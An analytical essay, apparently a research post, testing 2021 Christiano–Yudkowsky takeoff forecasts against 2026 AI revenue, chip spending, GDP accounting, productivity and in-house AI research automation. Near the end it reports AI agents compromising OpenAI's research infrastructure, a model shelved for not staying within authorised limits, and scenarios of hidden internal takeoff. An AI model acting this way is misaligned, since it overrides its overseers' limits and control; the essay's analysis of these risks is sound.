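Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development (R&D) in 2021, and about $100 billion on computer hardware R&D. He expected spending to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. In his logged chat with Yudkowsky, he named three signs that things were getting crazy: Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmakers expanding so fast that they bid up the prices of their inputs, and investors pushing up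 the value of AI companies. Yudkowsky expected bureaucracy to prevent much GDP from resulting, but conceded that so much spending might by itself add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output.

### What customers pay for AI

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Nobody audits these figures, and a fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue in any year so far.

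OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Reports in mid-August 2026 put it at just over $40 billion. In late September, Axios reported that it was close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Revenue could have risen that much in six weeks, but the reports may also have counted different things. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source. If both the Axios and Reuters figures are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue is about $135 billion.

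Christiano thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year without any dramatic break. The two biggest sellers of AI models have reached about half that amount, and their revenue has been more than tripling each year.

He greatly underestimated revenue from coding tools. He guessed that Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which gives at most $320 million in 2026 if the doubling began in 2021. In February 2026, nine months after Claude Code's general release, Anthropic put its run rate at more than $2.5 billion. Anthropic's total run rate was then $14 billion and has more than quadrupled since, so Claude Code probably now earns several times its February figure.

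Coding tools were also one of the fields where Yudkowsky would have bet on a jump in income. He and Christiano discussed a bet in which Christiano would win if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier, but they never agreed how to measure jumpiness. Claude Code's income looks like a jump, but the combined income of all coding tools looks smoother because programmers were already paying for GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Yudkowsky's forecast was also very wide. He said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two years.

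Christiano's broader expectation, that R&D rarely produces something worth far more than it cost, has held up so far, because the industry still spends much more than it takes in as revenue.

### Chips, data centres and Nvidia's markup

Most of that spending goes on data centres and the chips inside them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. By July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total is probably higher now. The money also pays for warehouses, search engines and ordinary cloud computing, but AI explains most of the increase.

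Shulman predicted in 2021 that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates. He pointed out that the market value of Nvidia, the largest seller of these chips, already required further very rapid growth to justify it. Nvidia sold about $2.9 billion of data-centre products in the autumn quarter of 2021, and it reported sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its data-centre sales have roughly doubled every year, on average, for five years.

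Christiano expected Nvidia itself to do less well. He thought it sold its chips at ten times their cost because it was so far ahead of its competitors, and that rivals such as Google would reduce this markup. He had already moved money from Nvidia into other chip companies and earned less as a result, since Nvidia's shares rose by 70% over that year and the others by 50%. He said he liked the bet even more for the following year.

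The markup has grown instead. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 65% in late 2021 and is now 74.8%. This means Nvidia sold its products for about 2.9 times their cost then and sells them for about 4 times their cost now. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, so they are not directly comparable with Christiano's ten. Nvidia expects a slightly lower margin of 71–72% next quarter, the first sign of a decline, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

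Christiano's prediction about input prices has held up better. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and factory capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that multi-year contracts for memory chips account for most of the latest increase.

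World output is about $125 trillion a year, and American output about $32 trillion. The table compares the main sums with both.

| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's run rate (unnamed sources) | 70 | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's run rate (one unnamed source) | 65 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Nvidia's sales, latest quarter times four | 463 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
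| Capital spending planned by the four companies | 725 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The rows overlap, so they don't add up to an industry total. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products last quarter, and their payments appear in both of the last two rows. The shares are also only a guide to size, since GDP leaves out what a company buys from its suppliers.

The four companies plan to spend more than five times what OpenAI and Anthropic take in. This fits Christiano's prediction that trillions would go into AI "largely in hopes of future profit". Yudkowsky had doubted that investment would rise so fast without huge profits in prospect, but companies invested before the profits came.

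### Growth since 2021

World growth has stayed close to its trend throughout. The table shows real growth in each year. The IMF revises its world figures by a few tenths of a percentage point between editions.

| Year | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| 2022 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 2023 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 2.3% |

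The 2021 figures reflect a rebound from the pandemic, which Yudkowsky had wanted to exclude from any bet. World output rises by about 14% over the four years to 2026, close to the 13% that steady growth of 3% a year would have produced. Christiano's test requires output to double in four years.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made the American forecast for 2026 in September, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), a Russian financial news report. The forecast now looks a little low. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, which is how much output would rise if it kept that pace for a year. Total income, which is counted separately and should equal output, rose by 4.4%.

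That is fast for the United States, but quarterly growth varies widely. It was 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5% in the fourth, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Over the four quarters to September 2026, these rates average about 2.4%.

Statisticians also revise their growth figures by large amounts. They first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% and raised it by 0.9 points a month later. They had raised the second quarter from 1.5% to 2.2%. These revisions are as large as most estimates of AI's effect on growth, so an apparent AI effect in the first release of a quarter's GDP may disappear in the next.

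### Why $100 of imported chips adds nothing to GDP

Many news reports credit AI investment with a large part of American growth, and others say it adds almost nothing. Much of the difference comes from imports.

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up what people, companies and governments spend, then subtracting imports because some of that spending buys foreign goods. NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (2025) describes how American statisticians do this.

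Suppose an American company spends $150 on a small data centre. It pays $100 for chips from a factory in Taiwan and $50 to American builders and electricians.

| | US investment | US imports | US GDP | Taiwan's GDP | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | +$100 | $100, subtracted | $0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Building work | +$50 | $0 | +$50 | $0 | +$50 |
| Total | +$150 | $100, subtracted | +$50 | +$100 | +$150 |

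Subtracting imports cancels the $100 that statisticians counted under investment for something produced abroad. It does not mean that imports harm the economy.

The best-known estimate that doesn't subtract imports came from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, which made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in that period. Excluding this investment, the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Furman added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and faster growth in other sectors might have offset about half of the loss.

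Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, subtracted the imports and concluded that AI investment had added basically nothing to American growth in 2025. He said much of the spending raised output in Taiwan and South Korea instead. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% that year.

In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and in software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Business investment as a whole rose at a 12.7% rate. It makes up about a seventh of GDP, so it contributed about 1.8 of the 3.4 percentage points of growth in the first estimate, before subtracting imports.

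Imports subtracted nearly twice as much from second-quarter growth as investment added. Consumer spending added about 2.5 points, investment 0.8 and exports 0.5, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). These total 3.8 points, but GDP grew by 2.2%. Government spending subtracted a little, so imports must have subtracted about 1.5 points. Not all of those imports were chips and servers, though The National Memo attributes most of the growing trade deficit to computer chips.

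Hatzius's "basically nothing" is probably too low, because much of an AI chip's price pays for work done in the United States. If Nvidia sells a chip for $100 and pays $25 to have it made in Taiwan, the other $75 goes to American engineers and Nvidia's profits, so the United States produced $75 of the chip's value. How much of this reaches American GDP depends on where Nvidia books its sales and what value customs officials record when the finished server arrives. The true contribution of AI investment therefore lies somewhere between zero and Furman's figure of a little over one percentage point, and nobody has measured it well.

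Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about world output, however, which includes every chip wherever it is made. The planned spending of the four big American companies rose by about $315 billion this year. That is a quarter of 1% of world output, so even if all of it was extra production, it raised world growth by about 0.25 points. Yudkowsky guessed correctly that such spending might add hundreds of billions of dollars a year and that this would be small.

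The true figure is lower still, because AI takes workers and materials away from other projects. The National Memo reports that American companies have barely increased their real spending on other types of equipment in two years, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Some of the extra spending on computers also reflects higher prices, which don't count as real growth. However, the same article suggests that rich households are spending more because AI has raised the value of their shares. Their spending on things like restaurants and health care raises GDP even if nobody uses AI.

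### Building data centres and using them

Data centres count towards GDP when companies build them, even if the AI they were built for fails completely. Christiano's argument depends on growth from using AI, because only useful AI can go on to transform one industry after another.

Growth from construction also ends sooner, because it depends on the increase in spending rather than the amount. If the four companies spend $725 billion again next year, their data-centre spending will add nothing to growth, and if they cut the total to $500 billion, it will reduce growth. Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics, quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), credits the "rampant AI boom" for the strong third quarter. He expects growth next year to rely increasingly on capital spending, driven by AI and defence. Capital spending would have to keep rising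 for that to happen.

AI companies' revenue is a sign that people use AI, but it doesn't translate directly into GDP. If a household pays $20 for a chatbot, the $20 counts as consumer spending in GDP. If a law firm pays $20, statisticians normally treat it as a cost of producing legal advice, like electricity. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $20 and the law firm's falls by $20, so GDP changes only if the firm produces more advice or does the same work with fewer people, who then produce something else.

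The two companies' combined run rate has risen by roughly $100 billion from about $30 billion at the end of 2025. That increase would be about 0.3% of American GDP if every dollar were new output. Customers could gain much more than they pay, as Yudkowsky noted in 2021, but those gains have to appear as more output per hour of work.

Shulman predicted that the buyers of AI chips would get net value from them, so profits are another place to look for gains from AI. The clearest profits so far have gone to Nvidia, which sells the chips. Its operating income rose by about $14 billion between the last two quarters, or $55 billion at an annual rate. That is about a quarter of the $206 billion by which BEA says the profits of all American corporations rose in the third quarter. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's quarter ends a month later and its accounts follow different rules. Nvidia's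 profits also don't show whether its customers are benefiting, since a company that sells equipment can do very well long before its customers know whether they needed it.

### Is AI in the productivity figures?

American nonfarm businesses produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. BLS calculated that figure before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of output, so it will probably be revised up.

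Something has therefore improved by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Economists disagree about whether it is AI.

Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Statisticians had just cut their count of new jobs by about 400,000 while output stayed strong, so fewer people had produced that output than previously thought. He thinks AI is part of the reason for the growth, and argued that companies were leaving the costly early part of the J-curve and starting to benefit.

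His estimate now looks too high. He took growth in the last quarter of 2025 to be 3.7%, but BEA's April estimate was 0.5%, which makes output at the end of the year about 0.8% lower. Productivity growth for 2025 would then be about 0.2 points lower when comparing yearly averages, or 0.8 points lower when comparing the end of 2025 with the end of 2024. A long government shutdown accounts for some of the weak growth that quarter, so the quarter is not good evidence against him either.

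Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote the same month that AI was everywhere except in the economic data. He couldn't see it in figures for employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the technology giants. Hatzius's work on imports doesn't settle this disagreement, because it covers the building of data centres rather than their use.

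It is hard to credit AI with the whole improvement because the faster growth dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and includes the upheaval of the pandemic. The time Americans report saving with generative AI would raise productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, the same as the improvement, but only if their estimates are correct and they use all the saved time productively.

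Changes in who is working can also raise average productivity without making anyone more productive. Suppose 80 workers each produce $100 an hour and 20 workers each produce $40, for an average of $88. If one of the less productive workers leaves the country, the average rises by about 0.5%. Hours worked in American businesses grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter, and the government has deported many construction workers, according to The National Memo. Companies have also given their staff more equipment, which raises output per hour even if TFP stays the same.

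If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should speed up most, and the data only partly match that pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, information and finance, the two heaviest users, each added about half a percentage point to growth, while retail, which uses AI much less, subtracted 0.27 points. But manufacturers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, also added half a point, even though few factories use AI on the production line. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter. Finance had been one of the biggest drags on growth at the start of the year, when its staff were using AI just as heavily.

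The figures are consistent with AI adding anywhere from nothing to a few tenths of a percentage point to American productivity growth. They rule out gains close to those Christiano expected before a takeoff.

Workers received 53.0% of the income from business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the figures began in 1947. This also fits his picture of a world in which machines do more of the work. But the share has been falling since about 2000, so AI can have caused only the latest part of the decline.

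### How the 2021 statements about money have held up

| Statement in September 2021 | Position in November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: coding tools start below $10 million a year and double annually | Claude Code alone passed $2.5 billion by February | Missed, far too low |
| Christiano: AI revenue rises smoothly to a few hundred billion dollars a year | About $135 billion for the two biggest sellers of models, unaudited | On course |
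| Christiano: Google spends hundreds of billions on automating AI research | Alphabet plans about $200 billion of capital spending for all purposes | Not yet |
| Christiano: trillions a year go into AI and hardware R&D, with revenue probably in the trillions too | $725 billion planned by four companies, only part of it for R&D | Not yet |
| Christiano: chipmakers expand and bid up the prices of inputs | Computer prices are rising after decades of decline | Met |
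| Christiano: Nvidia's markup erodes | Gross margin up from about 65% to 74.8% | Missed so far |
| Shulman: use of AI chips grows at enormous rates | Nvidia's data-centre sales up about 37-fold in five years | Met |
| Shulman: buyers of those chips gain more than they pay | Large profits for Nvidia, unclear for its customers | Not settled |
| Yudkowsky: massive spending on AI adds little to GDP | World growth of 3.1–3.6% every year since 2022 | Met so far |
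| Yudkowsky: AI revenue does not reach the trillions | Revenue roughly a tenth of that, and tripling | Not yet tested |

AI has earned money faster than Christiano expected, and one company has kept a larger share of it than he expected. Neither result fits well with Yudkowsky's expectation that bureaucracy would block most ways of making huge profits from AI. Christiano also said he would worry if AI spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, but it rose by a factor of about 1.8 in 2026.

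Yudkowsky's correct prediction about GDP does little so far to favor his view over Christiano's. AI revenue is only about 0.1% of world output, so Christiano would not expect faster world growth yet either. The next table assumes that the $135 billion in AI revenue triples every year, that each dollar is new output, and that world output otherwise stays at $125 trillion.

| Year | AI revenue | Added to world growth that year |
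|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.4 trillion | 0.2 points |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 0.6 points |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | 1.9 points |
| 2030 | $10.9 trillion | 5.8 points |

Revenue growth may slow long before then, as it does for nearly every company that grows this fast. Customers could also gain several times what they pay, which would bring the effect forward by a year or so. In the simple model of smooth AI progress, the world passes the four-year test if AI's output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year, and threefold growth is close to that limit.

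On this path, AI revenue would reach the trillions in 2028, as Christiano expected, while world GDP growth was still below 4%. If a decisive system arrived that year, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about revenue but right about GDP.

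## Can AI speed up AI research without showing in GDP?

That projection counts only the AI that companies sell. They also use their best models to build the next ones, and this internal use brings in no revenue until someone buys the result. An AI company could therefore get much closer to a decisive system while world growth stays ordinary, even if laws and bottlenecks hold back the rest of the economy less than Yudkowsky thinks.

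### How GDP counts a company's own research

Statisticians can value research that one company does for another at its price. Research that a company does for itself has no price, so under the System of National Accounts, the international manual for calculating GDP, they value it at what it cost in wages, materials and the use of buildings and computers. They value software that a company writes for itself the same way. Both count as investment, so the spending adds to GDP in the year it happens, whatever the company discovers.

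Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI research. In the second year, its own model lets its researchers achieve twice as much for the same money. In the third year, the company sells a better product to households.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Improvements found | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra sales | none | none | $5 billion |
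| Counted in GDP | $10 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |

If the company had instead used AI to find the same 10 improvements for $5 billion, GDP would have fallen by $5 billion until the spare staff and computers were in use elsewhere. Adjusting for inflation doesn't capture the extra research either, because statisticians base the price index for research mainly on the cost of its inputs.

Counting AI research at its full value would add little to world growth, because the budgets are small. AI companies publish little about what they spend on research. If the leading ones together spent $250 billion a year, almost twice the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, that would be 0.2% of world output. Doubling the research they get for that money would add a one-time 0.2% to world output. Economists could easily miss that increase, even though AI might be improving twice as fast.

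### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. This is the share of lines added to Anthropic's main code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. But the share doesn't measure speed, since a programmer who dictated every line to Claude would score 100% even if they worked no faster than before.

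Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

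METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

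Despite these figures, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with a fourfold gain per person because research also needs computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. By their method, a 1% increase in labour then raises total research effort by about a third of 1%, so four times as much labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain would be smaller still if staff have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

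In September Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working with no person involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

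The index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose human time is the only limit. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for the roughly 64% at AL3, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records.

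Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude often helps when a researcher has gone off course, but it doesn't yet have better judgement than a researcher who is doing well.

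In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

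The agents still need a lot of help. In more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what they wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and the company does not expect its overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

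The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. None of this counts as sales. GDP includes it as part of the cost of research, valued at what OpenAI spent on the computing, which is presumably less than customers would pay.

Both companies measure themselves, choose what to publish and have reasons to want a particular answer, such as impressing investors with a high figure or reassuring regulators with a low one. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmark scores may not reflect how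 much companies actually automate, and suggests measures such as capital's share of research spending.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

If AI speeds up AI research only a little, AI companies' internal progress stays close to what customers see. Internal progress could get far ahead if each improvement in AI led to an equal or larger one. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

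The loop they describe runs from better algorithms to a more capable model, from the model to more research, and from more research to better algorithms. They estimate its strength as follows:

1. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year. So 1% more research effort gives about 1% better algorithms.
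2. Algorithms that are 1% better raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points.
3. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5) to produce another point.

They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI now makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as they say, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4.

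At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point more, which leads to about 0.35 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. Research feedback would then eventually make AI progress more than twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but progress would not accelerate without limit. If labour is only a third of research effort, 9% becomes about 3% and the total falls to 1.2 points.

These figures could be far off. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They have almost no direct evidence on how much a better model adds to research, and they think the gain per point has been rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper also cites a 2025 survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold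 acceleration in effective compute by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave it an 8% chance.

A spurt could also end early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient.

The paper distinguishes narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy grew at the same rate as before. This is perhaps because AI gets very good at tasks a computer can check, such as optimising code, but lacks the data to improve as fast at messier work.

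But an AI that is very good only at tuning algorithms is not obviously able to overpower anyone. For Yudkowsky's prediction to hold, the AI would also need either dangerous narrow skills, such as breaking into computer systems, or a late jump from narrow to broad abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe a way this jump could happen. A narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn quickly from very few examples, and its broad abilities might then improve rapidly. If the discovery happened inside a company, the economy would have little time to respond.

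### Why AI companies sell their models anyway

Customers pay for some of the training of AI models. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still cover most of AI companies' spending, so a company could keep a model to itself for a while. But investors expect sales eventually, and presumably won't keep funding a company without seeing some.

Serving customers also takes less computing power from research than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving customers. About 90% of the research computing went to experiments and other work, and only 10% to the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers, it would have lost all of its revenue and its researchers would have had 40% more computing power. With computing at two thirds of research costs,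 that would have raised research effort by about 25%.

The 2026 split may be quite different. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it has not published the share itself. As AI gets better at research, an hour of computing could become worth more to a company's own researchers than to any customer, much as Shulman expected in 2021. Companies would then have the most reason to withhold their models when the models were most powerful.

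Competition discourages companies from holding back models. If one company holds back a model and its rival sells an equally good one, the first loses customers without gaining any lead. Internal models can be far ahead of public ones only if one company is well ahead of everyone else or all the leading companies hold back at about the same time.

In a 2025 essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy rather than from automating research. They pointed out that research explains only a modest part of past growth. They also argued that an AI able to do everything a researcher does would need so many different skills that it could do most other jobs too, so companies would already be selling it for those jobs.

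That argument is stronger for a biologist, who has to handle samples and equipment, than for an AI researcher, who works almost entirely on a computer. An AI company also needs no licence to use its own model and has staff who understand it. AI now plays a large part in more than 90% of the research and development at Anthropic, while only about a quarter of American firms use AI at all. Internal use is well ahead of broad automation today, even if broad automation eventually proves more valuable.

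Even when companies sell their models, AI progress doesn't always show up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company's revenue can pay for more chips and data, and so for better models, without much effect on the whole economy. OpenAI and Anthropic earn enough to fund a great deal of research, but their revenue is tiny compared with world output.

This can't continue for long if progress depends on buying ever more computing power. If capital spending by the four big technology companies kept growing as fast as it did in 2026 and all of it was extra output, it would add about 0.5 points to world growth in 2027, 0.8 in 2028 and 1.5 in 2029, when the spending would reach 3.4% of world output. Economists would notice that. Building the data centres would also need land, power and permits, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three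 months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to the Economist. For progress to stay invisible in GDP into the 2030s, companies would have to get much more from roughly the same number of chips, as self-sustaining acceleration would allow.

### How long would the best models have to stay inside?

So far, in the known cases, AI companies have mostly used new models internally for weeks or months before making them public. Anthropic's research staff were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the company announced it in April. By 20 July, OpenAI was running experiments on models of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, and it began offering Astra to customers on 3 September. Companies may have used these models for longer than they have disclosed.

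Safety concerns have recently delayed some model releases. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A shelved model brings in no revenue, but its owner may still be able to use it for research.

Such a model can be hard to use inside the company too. In July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Research continued on weaker models, which took up about 85% of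 the freed computing power.

Growth stays flat if the gap and the deployment lag together last at least as long as the run-up. The run-up starts with the first AI that could visibly raise world growth if everyone used it, and ends with the decisive system.

| Run-up | Deployment lag | Gap needed to keep growth flat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3 years | 3 years | none |
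| 1 year | 3 months | 9 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | none |

Davidson's median estimate for a similar transition is about three years. With a deployment lag of one year, the leading companies would have to withhold their best models for about two years, more than ten times the roughly six weeks known for Astra. That seems unlikely while several companies compete for the same customers, unless governments forbid releases but allow research to continue.

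A nine-month gap between internal use and release is much easier to imagine. The leading companies could all delay releases after a serious accident, or one could find its model more valuable to its own researchers than to customers. Internal use alone could therefore keep growth flat if the run-up to takeoff took a year or less. But withholding the last few models would not hide the economic value that Shulman expected earlier, weaker AI to have produced by then.

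The gap matters most if customers can put new models to use quickly, as Christiano expects. If customers need three years, as in the third row, growth would stay flat even if every company released each model on the day its training finished.

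## Which observations could separate the two views before a takeoff?

Outsiders can't easily see how far a company's internal models are ahead of its products, so they need other signs of whether growth will pick up before a takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for such signs to bet on in 2021 and had trouble finding any.

Yudkowsky and Christiano expect almost the same things in the near term, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that their two worlds "look the same until you are dead". In comments under their log, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He added that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines on graphs.

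Christiano doubted that they agreed so completely. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose, and said that if they did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't later claim those years as a success. Yudkowsky thought Christiano should write down his own forecast first and let him object. He also kept a rough tally of which view new AI research supported. In their logged chat, he counted one result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view and thought EfficientZero, the Atari-playing program, was strong evidence against it.

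The other obstacle was payment, because Yudkowsky's forecast comes true only when the world ends, and he can't collect then. Paying him first is one solution. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. But that bet is about the date of a catastrophe, and Christiano could agree with Yudkowsky on the date while disagreeing about the growth beforehand.

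### The tests proposed in 2021

The clearest test Christiano proposed was whether world output would grow 10% in a single year before doom, which he thought very likely. Anyone can check this each year, and no year has come close. Even the 2021 rebound from the pandemic, which Yudkowsky wanted to exclude, reached only 6.6%. However, the test can only be settled in Christiano's favor. If AI revenue kept tripling every year and each dollar were new output, world growth would first pass 10% in 2031, so ordinary growth in 2027 or 2028 would not count against his view.

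The two sides never agreed on the measure of jumpiness that their bet on coding tools needed. Christiano came close to one when he guessed that the value of machine translation would grow more like twofold than tenfold a year, and that most of the growth, on a log scale, would come in years when the value less than tripled. The combined revenue of all coding tools isn't public, but Claude Code's first nine months on sale look jumpy by that standard.

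It's still only weak evidence for Yudkowsky. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly but thought the size of each step would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. Yudkowsky had also allowed for five years of stagnation, and a forecast that allows for nearly every outcome gains little support when one of them happens.

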